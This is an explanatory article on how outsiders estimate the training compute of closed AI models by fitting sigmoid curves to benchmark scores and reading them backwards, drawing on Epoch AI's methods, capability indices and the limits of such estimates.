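# Estimating the training compute of closed AI models from their benchmark scores

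## What is being estimated, and why would test scores reveal it?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Llama 3.1-405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Models differ so widely in compute that researchers compare them by order of magnitude, or factors of ten.

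Many developers do not publish this figure for their strongest models. Outsiders can try to estimate it from the model's scores on standard tests: they plot score against compute for models whose compute they know, fit a curve, and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. A "closed model" here means one whose developer withholds both the training compute and the details needed to calculate it. (Elsewhere the word usually means that the public cannot download the model, which is a different matter, since some downloadable models have undisclosed compute.)

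A model's total training compute depends on what is counted. A widely used definition comes from *Estimation*, the method notes for a public database maintained by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch AI counts pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and adds the compute of any earlier pretrained model that went into the new one. It records later fine-tuning separately and leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments, which can be costly. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which the final pretraining run accounted for only $2 million.

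### Two direct calculations

With the right inputs, anyone can work out training compute on the back of an envelope. The first method counts operations. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

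training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its compute was about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer trains on the same data more than once, the token count includes every pass. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters go into the formula. DeepSeek-V2, one such model, had 21 billion active parameters and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

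The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical of large training runs. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2-70B on Nvidia A100 chips, which have a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the training compute is 1,720,320 × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within 10% of the first estimate.

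The two methods do not always agree so well. For Llama 3-70B, counting operations gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the hardware method gives 9.8 × 10^24. Epoch AI entered their geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24, in its table of benchmark results. So even "known" compute can be uncertain by tens of per cent. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

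Training compute can sometimes be estimated from partial information about a model's cost or hardware. Press reports said that the French company Mistral spent under €20 million on its Mistral Large model. Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that the full €20 million went to renting chips at €1.90 per chip-hour and that utilisation was 30%. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI had only second-hand accounts of the hardware and training duration. It estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a fivefold range.

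### What developers withhold

Each formula needs all of its factors, and most of them are missing for the leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. Only two, IBM and the business-software firm Writer, disclosed the compute of the final training run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the image-model company Midjourney scored zero on all nine questions about compute. The inputs to the first formula were often missing too. Five of the 13 companies gave the size of their training data, and six, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, which includes its size.

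Some disclosure has also declined. AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The average score on the whole index fell from 58 to 41 out of 100 over the same year, although stricter questions and a different set of companies may explain part of the drop. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* listed parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration as undisclosed for several of the most resource-intensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

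Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models thought to have used the most. These are also the models for which the figure matters most. An outsider who fits a curve to models with published figures is therefore probably fitting it to smaller models than the one under study.

### Why anyone wants the number

One use of compute estimates is to track the industry's growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Forecasts of cost, electricity demand and future capabilities build on the growth trend, which depends on having some compute figure for each of the biggest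 models.

Regulators also use training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and such a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give developers a hardware-based and an architecture-based method for estimating compute. Developers must keep the error within 30%, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Outsiders who lack the inputs to these calculations can't expect to be that precise.

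Other companies may need the figure too. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a firm that modifies another developer's model can take on legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines set fallback thresholds for firms that cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure. The number of models near such legal thresholds is also rising fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

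Researchers also want to know training compute so they can measure how much of the improvement in AI comes from scale and how much from better methods. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* puts this reason first. A test-based estimate is of little help here because it converts score into compute at an assumed rate, and that rate is what these researchers want to measure. For the same reason, Epoch AI tells users of its database to leave such estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

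### What a benchmark score can register

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage correct. Two benchmarks come up often in this field. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems, and the model has to produce the answer itself.

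Two models may get the same score even if one was trained with ten times the compute of the other, when both are near the benchmark's floor, the score expected from random guessing. On GPQA Diamond the floor is about 25%, which is what Llama 2-70B scored in Epoch AI's tests. Some models score even lower, such as Yi-34B, which got 16%. Epoch AI attributes such results to models failing to understand the format of the question, which has little to do with their knowledge of science. Guessing almost never works on MATH Level 5, so its floor is close to zero, and the small model Mistral 7B scored 3%.

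Benchmarks also have a ceiling, which can be below 100% because a correct answer earns no mark if the answer key is wrong. When Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, it corrected errors in 42% of the problems and scores went up, according to a summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Once models score close to the ceiling, their scores no longer distinguish large amounts of compute from very large ones. A benchmark is informative about compute only between its floor and ceiling, so it becomes less useful for estimating the compute of new models as they improve.

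### Why scores rise with compute

More compute allows for a larger model, more training text, or both, and either one makes the model better at predicting text. The returns diminish in a regular way, with each tenfold increase in compute cutting the reducible part of the prediction error by a roughly constant proportion over a wide range. Charts therefore plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies it by ten. Benchmark questions vary in difficulty, so a steadily improving model's score tends to rise gradually. It rises slowly at first, faster in the middle, and slowly again near the maximum, which gives an S-shaped curve.

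Compute predicts benchmark scores best within a family of models that one developer trains with the same recipe at different sizes. Epoch AI cites successful predictions of this kind for GPT-4's coding performance and for Llama 3 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Recipes differ between families, and compute predicts scores less well there, though the two are still correlated.

Epoch AI measured that looser relationship across developers, using models released up to early 2025. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better than chance. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, scores rose faster, by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but varied much more around the trend. Both trends exclude the strongest models of the period, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI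 had no compute estimates for them.

These slopes also determine how much an error in a score changes the compute estimate. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a three-point difference on GPQA Diamond corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute, and repeating the same test can easily change a score by two or three points. Scatter between models causes much larger errors. Llama 3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used almost the same compute, 7.9 × 10^24 and 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but scored 22% and 58% on MATH Level 5. Someone who knew only the slope and the two scores would conclude that Qwen had used about 130 times as much compute as Llama.

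### The idea and its weak point

The method fits a curve to the scores of reference models whose training compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. The result is the amount that a typical reference model would have needed to do as well. It matches what the closed model's developer actually used only if that developer turned compute into test performance about as efficiently as the others did. A strong correlation across many models does not guarantee this for any one of them. A score depends on both the amount of compute and the quality of the data and methods, and we can't separate their effects using the score alone.

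Models with known training compute show that estimates based on a single benchmark score can be far off. DeepSeek-V2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B both scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, although Nemotron used 18 times as much compute (1.8 × 10^25 FLOP against 1.0 × 10^24). Any method that uses only this score must give both models the same compute estimate.

Estimates based on scores can also rank two models' training compute in the wrong order, even when both models come from one developer. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed the company's earlier GPT-4.5 with less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, but its higher scores would suggest that it used more. Conversely, Grok 4's scores would give little indication of its extra compute. xAI pretrained it on more data than any previous model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*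 reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

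## How is the curve fitted and read backwards?

Epoch AI has published a procedure for estimating training compute from benchmark scores. It used the procedure on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro while counting how many models had passed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI fits a separate curve for each benchmark, reads a compute estimate off each one and takes the median. It then adjusts the result if it knows anything useful about the developer's resources.

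### Fitting one curve per benchmark

The fit starts from a table of benchmark scores for the reference models and the closed models under study. Epoch AI collected reported results on tests such as GPQA, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects) and the SEAL leaderboards, which the data company Scale AI runs. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate depend less on the quirks of any one. Some of the "known" compute figures are themselves rough estimates, including the figure for Mistral Large, one of Epoch AI's example reference models.

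Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so each needs its own curve. Epoch AI uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends. Its written description gives no formula, but the simplest version is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log10 C − m)))

where C is training compute and s is the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The number m measures the benchmark's difficulty: it is the value of log10 C at which a model reaches s = 0.5. The number b measures steepness. With b = 1, a model needs about 4.4 orders of magnitude more compute to climb from s = 0.1 to s = 0.9, and with b = 2 it needs half that.

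A sigmoid levels off at a floor and a ceiling, as test scores do. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) gives this reason for using one. A straight line would eventually predict scores above 100%. The sigmoid also has only two unknowns, which helps when few reference models have a score on a given benchmark.

The formula assumes that a model with no ability scores zero. On a multiple-choice test it would score something by luck, so the raw score needs a correction:

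s = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

With four options the chance score is 0.25, so a raw score of 70% becomes 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60, meaning the model got 60% of the available marks above chance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also corrects for guessing in its scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured the chance score instead of assuming it, by training ten tiny models and averaging their results. When they tested predictions for larger models, they also excluded from the fit any model that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores were too erratic.

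A little algebra turns the sigmoid into a straight line. The formula implies that s / (1 − s) = e^(b(log10 C − m)), and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

logit(s) = b(log10 C − m), where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

Two points determine a straight line, so two reference models are enough to find b and m. With more than two, a computer searches for the values that bring the curve closest to all the scores. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, Llama 3-70B (7.9 × 10^24 FLOP) scored 38% and Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) scored 51%. The corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.35, and the curve through them has b = 1.36 and m = 26.05. It predicts 29% for the much smaller Llama 3-8B, which scored 30%.

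### Choosing the reference models

Over time, developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. An old reference model may therefore have needed far more compute to reach its score than a recent closed model would, and including it would then inflate the estimate of the closed model's compute. To limit this problem, Epoch AI fitted a curve to Meta's Llama 3 models alone and kept other reference models only if they scored higher than that curve predicted for their compute.

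The GPQA Diamond curve above can illustrate the rule, although Epoch AI's actual selection drew on more than this one benchmark:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score predicted by the Llama 3 curve | Actual score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 29% | 42% | keep |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 40% | 34% | drop |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 44% | 42% | drop |
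| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 45% | 33% | drop |

DeepSeek-V2 and Nemotron have the same score, but only DeepSeek-V2 stays in the fit, because it used much less compute. Removing the inefficient models raises the curve, which lowers the compute estimate for any given score.

Epoch AI chose this cut-off because it thought the closed models in question were probably more efficient than Llama 3. The Llama 3 family is also convenient because its three sizes span a fiftyfold range of compute, and Meta disclosed enough to calculate the compute used for each. But the filter still assumes that the closed model's developer is about as efficient as the reference developers, now the better ones instead of the average. If the closed model is even more efficient, the estimate will still be too high.

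The filter also biases the estimates. Scores depend partly on luck, and of the models near the cut-off, the filter keeps those that were lucky on the test. The remaining scores are therefore slightly too high, which raises the curve a little too far and makes the compute estimates a little too low. Discarding models also leaves fewer points to fit. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores may relate differently to training compute.

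### Inverting the curve

To read the curve backwards, solve the straight-line equation for compute:

log10 C = m + logit(s) / b

GPT-4o scored 49% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, or 0.32 after the chance correction. The logit of 0.32 is −0.754, so the Llama 3 curve gives log10 C = 26.05 − 0.754 / 1.36 = 25.49, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The same calculation for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 56%, gives 6.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI's published estimates, which use many benchmarks and a wider set of reference models, are 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude therefore appears to have used twice as much compute as GPT-4o when the estimate uses only GPQA Diamond, but almost the same amount in Epoch AI's broader estimates.

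Fitting compute as a function of score avoids the inversion, but it gives different estimates whenever the reference models scatter around the trend. With straight-line fits, it pulls every estimate towards the reference models' average log compute. Each estimate's distance from that average is r² times what the inverted curve gives, where r is the correlation between score and log compute. If r = 0.8, a closed model that the inverted curve puts one order of magnitude above the average ends up only 0.64 orders of magnitude above it. This would be sensible for a model picked at random from the same population as the reference models. But people are usually interested in closed models because they may be larger than the rest, and for those models it would tend to produce underestimates.

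### A worked example with three benchmarks

All the numbers in this example are invented. A closed model takes three benchmarks, A, B and C. Benchmark A has four options per question, so correcting for chance turns the model's raw score of 70% into s = 0.60. The scores for B and C already include any correction needed.

| Benchmark | s | b | m | log10 C | Imputed compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
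| A | 0.60 | 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 + 0.405 / 1.0 = 25.41 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| B | 0.75 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 24.8 + 1.099 / 1.5 = 25.53 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.8 | 25.5 | 25.5 − 0.619 / 0.8 = 24.73 | 5.3 × 10^24 |

The median is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Averaging the three values of log10 C instead gives 25.22, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third lower, because the low estimate from benchmark C reduces the average. If that estimate were ten times lower still, averaging the logs would give 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the median would not change.

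This resistance to outliers is a good reason to use the median, since a single benchmark can give a badly wrong estimate, for example when its questions have leaked into a model's training data. But the median ignores how far away the other estimates are, and with three benchmarks it is just one of the three estimates. It also doesn't correct errors that all the benchmarks share. If the closed model's developer is twice as efficient as the reference developers, every curve gives twice the true compute, and so does the median.

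In this example, putting the raw 0.70 into benchmark A's formula without correcting for chance would give an estimate of 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the correct one.

Small differences in score change the estimate much more near the ends of the curve than in the middle. On benchmark A, raising the raw score from 70% to 71% increases the estimate by 14%. Going from 95% to 96% increases it by 73%, and going from 28% to 29% doubles it. At or below chance, the logit is undefined, so the benchmark gives no estimate. For example, GPQA Diamond would give none for DeepSeek LLM 67B, which scored 21%.

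A ceiling below 100% changes the estimate too. If errors in benchmark B's answer key limit even a perfect model to 0.90, the closed model's 0.75 is 83% of the maximum, and with b and m unchanged the estimate rises from 3.4 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25. In practice, refitting the curve with the lower ceiling would change b and m too. The fit can estimate the floor and ceiling along with the steepness and midpoint, but it then has four unknowns instead of two, and the data constrain the ceiling only weakly unless some reference models score close to it.

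### Adjusting for what is known about the developer

Epoch AI sometimes combines the median benchmark estimate with other evidence. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it used an estimate based on known hardware details, which gave a combined figure of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. For Mistral Large 2, it used information about Mistral's computing cluster and the company's previous model, which gave 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Such evidence is useful because its errors have different causes. If a developer is unusually efficient, every benchmark estimate is off in the same direction, but the number of chips the developer owns is unaffected.

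Outside information can also serve as a rough check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". At the prices and utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for Mistral Large, the imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about €65 million, which fits his description. Half or twice as much compute would also fit, so the check rules out only large errors.

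Some adjustments rely on assumptions about how developers behave. Inflection AI reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure reported for the earlier Inflection-2. Inflection-2.5 scored better on a range of benchmarks, and Epoch AI assumed that a company's better model would have used at least as much compute as its predecessor. That is plausible for two models released close together, but it later failed for GPT-5, which was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

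### The study behind the sigmoid

Epoch AI based its choice of curve on its 2023 study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, by David Owen. He gathered results for 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The scores came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks.

Owen plotted benchmark scores against "scaled compute", the amount of compute that would achieve a model's loss (its error at predicting text) with the best possible balance between model size and data. He estimated each model's loss with a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. Scaled compute is lower than actual compute for models that developers deliberately train on far more text than is optimal, to make them small and cheap to run. For example, Meta trained Llama 3-8B on about 1,900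 tokens per parameter, whereas the optimum is around 20 by a widely used rule that Krajewski and colleagues also follow. Reading Owen's curve backwards would give such a model's scaled compute and therefore underestimate the compute used to train it. Epoch AI's later procedure fits actual training compute, so differences in the balance between size and data add to the scatter around the curve.

To test the curves, Owen hid the results of the models with the most compute, fitted a sigmoid to the rest and predicted the hidden scores. When predicting one order of magnitude of compute beyond the fitted models, the average error on aggregate scores was 6 percentage points, and it grew gradually further out. The fit also had to include some models that had already made progress on the benchmark, because a curve fitted only to poor performers did little to predict a steep rise.

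Owen predicted scores from compute, and the error looks larger when estimating compute from scores. At the slope Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond, a 6-point error in the score becomes an error of about a factor of three in compute.

Single tasks were harder to predict than aggregates. More than half of the BIG-Bench tasks had errors below 10%, but errors were much larger on some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Models can go from failing a task to passing it over a narrow range of compute, and the jump comes at a different point for each task. Averaging many tasks spreads the jumps out, so the overall score rises smoothly. Averaging also cancels some of the random error in each task. A score such as MMLU already benefits from this because it combines results from dozens of subjects.

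### How well do these curves hold up?

Later work has supported the sigmoid shape. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed thousands of downloadable models on six benchmarks. They fitted curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. A more flexible curve, which could take almost any rising shape, predicted no better than the sigmoid. The two curves were also similar on GPQA Diamond when the researchers fitted them to frontier models with known compute.

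Their curves follow the top of the range of scores instead of the middle, so about 98% of models at each level of compute should score below the line. Epoch AI's Llama 3 filter also moves the curve toward the top, but by less. Reading such a curve backwards gives roughly the least compute with which a model could plausibly have reached its score, rather than the typical amount. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of models below a line fitted to one period was within two percentage points of the target in the next. On MATH Level 5, newer models exceeded the old line too often, so a curve for that benchmark goes out of date sooner.

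Krajewski and colleagues tested how closely compute predicts scores within a single training recipe. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held constant, they fitted a different S-shaped formula, −ln(s) = A / C^α, to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP by adjusting A and α. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics test GSM8K. These models shared one architecture and one mixture of training data, which is never true of reference models from competing companies.

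Even with a constant recipe, extending a curve far beyond its data is risky. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid to copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved early in a single training run. They used it to predict the final model's scores after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 5.5 points over ten benchmarks, but it ranged from almost nothing on one to 12.9 points on another. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the sigmoid fitted the early scores well but missed the final one by 10.5 points. A close fit to the reference models is therefore weak evidence that the curve gives a good estimate for a closed model that outscores all of them. The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so estimates above that level depend heavily on a part of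 the curve with little data.

Some tasks have no usable curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend. These failures are especially damaging when reading the curve backwards, because if scores rise and then fall, one score can match two different amounts of compute, and if there is no trend, it could match any amount.

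The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for the present purpose, though. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against loss, not compute, and counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of the loss made the trend a straight line. They counted sudden S-shaped rises as failures because such rises are hard to forecast, but a sigmoid can describe them well once there are models on both sides of the rise. Their other warning, that the trend on a task can change with the experimental set-up, applies directly. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that used more answer choices, among other differences. Scores for reference models and closed models should therefore come from the same version of a test.

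*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the results of research in this area mixed, and attributes this partly to complications that build up over several stages of training and many evaluations. More encouragingly, it also notes that loss corresponds closely to capability across model sizes and architectures if the pretraining data stay the same. Outsiders comparing companies cannot hold the data constant, and for a closed model they usually do not know what the data were.

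Choosing benchmarks carefully can reduce the errors. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, fitted curves to models of up to about 1 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. For each of 30 benchmarks, they also measured noise, meaning how much the large model's score fluctuated near the end of its training. Noisier benchmarks tended to have larger prediction errors (correlation 0.65).

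The predicted average over all 30 benchmarks was off by 2.3% of its true value, against 38.6% for GSM8K alone, which agrees with Owen's finding about aggregates. But some single benchmarks had smaller errors than the overall average, including SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, at 0.4%. The average of the six mathematics benchmarks had an error of 46%, which is worse than GSM8K alone. The small models could barely do the mathematics in any of the six, so averaging them did not remove the problem.

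## Can many benchmarks be merged into one scale, and what does that scale measure?

Epoch AI's procedure estimates compute separately from each benchmark, then combines the estimates. The alternative is to first combine all of a model's benchmark scores into a single capability score, then relate that score to training compute. This method needs only one curve for compute, and it can use benchmarks that few of the reference models have been tested on.

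### A capability score from a table of results

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built such a score in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 publicly available base models from 21 families. Base models have gone through pretraining but not instruction tuning. The eight benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. The resulting table had one row per model and one column per benchmark, with less than 1% of the entries missing.

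Scores in such a table tend to rise and fall together, since a model that does well on MMLU usually does well on HellaSwag too. Principal component analysis takes advantage of this by finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the table, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third is mainly programming.

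Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, meaning that the line accounted for over 90% of the variation). Each family had its own line, and most were broadly similar, but Microsoft's Phi models reached their capability with far less compute than the rest. Ruan and colleagues therefore propose that all families share the same few dimensions of capability and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

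Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the first component is largely a proxy for model size and therefore a poor measure of capability. A proxy for size is only partly useful for estimating training compute, which also depends on how much text the model was trained on. Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B have similar numbers of parameters, but Llama 3-8B used almost nine times as much compute because it trained on far more text. It scored 66% on MMLU, compared with 44% for Llama 2-7B.

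### Deriving equivalent compute

A weighted sum of test scores has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues converted it into FLOP. They first chose a target task and combined the three components, S1 to S3, into one number:

P = β1·S1 + β2·S2 + β3·S3 + α

A regression sets the weights β and the constant α so that a sigmoid of P fits the models' scores on the target task. Next, they picked a reference family whose compute they knew and fitted a straight line to its models:

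P = w log10 C + v

Here w is the capability that the family gains from each tenfold increase in compute, and v sets the height of the line. For any other model, they put its own P into this equation and solved for compute:

log10 C̄ = (P − v) / w

C̄ is the model's "f-equivalent FLOPs", where f is the reference family. It estimates how much compute a model from family f would need to match this one. Only P comes from the model under study, while w and v come from the reference family. Anyone can therefore calculate C̄ for a closed model, but the result may differ from the compute that the developer used.

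The data that Ruan and colleagues collected allow a simplified version of the calculation, with MMLU as the only benchmark and Llama 2 as the reference family. P is then the logit of the chance-corrected MMLU score. Llama 2-7B scored 43.8% with 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and Llama 2-70B scored 69.8% with ten times as much, which gives w = 1.49. Four other models come out as follows:

| Model | MMLU score | Actual compute (FLOP) | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Equivalent ÷ actual |
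|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 43.9% | 1.2 × 10^21 | 8.5 × 10^22 | about 70 |
| Qwen-14B | 67.7% | 2.5 × 10^23 | 7.0 × 10^23 | 2.8 |
| Llama-65B | 63.9% | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 0.9 |
| Falcon-180B | 69.6% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 0.2 |

The estimate is close for Llama-65B, which the same developer had trained a few months before Llama 2. It is almost five times too low for Falcon-180B and about 70 times too high for Phi-1.5. Ruan and colleagues point out that Phi's developers used other models to generate training text, and that the compute figure excludes the compute used to generate it. Phi's advantage is therefore smaller than it looks, by an unknown amount.

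Equivalent compute also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On HumanEval, Phi-1.5 scored 34%, higher than Llama 2-70B's 30%, so its equivalent compute there is more than 700 times its actual compute. On HellaSwag, it did worse than Llama 2-7B, which puts its equivalent compute below 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. An equivalent compute figure means little without the reference family and benchmarks used to estimate it.

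Ruan and colleagues tested whether their capability measure could predict other scores. In their standard test, they fitted curves to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2-7B, then predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, the capability measure predicted results much better than training compute did. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence, using only data from weaker models and no information about GPT-4's compute.

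These are good reasons to trust the capability scale, but they don't show whether C̄ matches the compute a developer used. The poor predictions from training compute suggest that it often won't. Ruan and colleagues attribute those poor predictions to differences in efficiency between model families, which also make it harder to infer compute from scores.

### Comparing models that took different tests

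Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, which is rarely available for closed models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Their equation is

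s = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(P − D)))

where P is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and b is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This is the same sigmoid that relates a single benchmark to compute, with P in place of log10 C and D in place of the midpoint m.

Nobody knows the capabilities in advance, so the computer estimates every P, D and b together, finding the values that best fit all the scores. This is possible because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and a second model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how the two models compare, and their other scores then show how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. A third model that took only the hard test can now go on the same scale as the first,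 although the two have no test in common.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers set both by convention. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1.

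### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI regularly updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, from old tests such as HellaSwag to very hard ones such as FrontierMath. Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer key, such as those in the first version of FrontierMath. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest.

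The current fit, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses the equation above but estimates a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best value, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and in principle a 10-point gap represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale.

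Two benchmarks from Epoch AI's explanation show how the index makes different tests comparable. WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. Their steepness differs, at 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. Solving the equation for capability gives

P = D + logit(s) / b

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML has an estimated capability of 145.4 + 0.364 / 0.08 = 150. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI also gets 145.4 + 0.944 / 0.21 = 150. The two models have the same estimated capability despite getting different scores on different tests.

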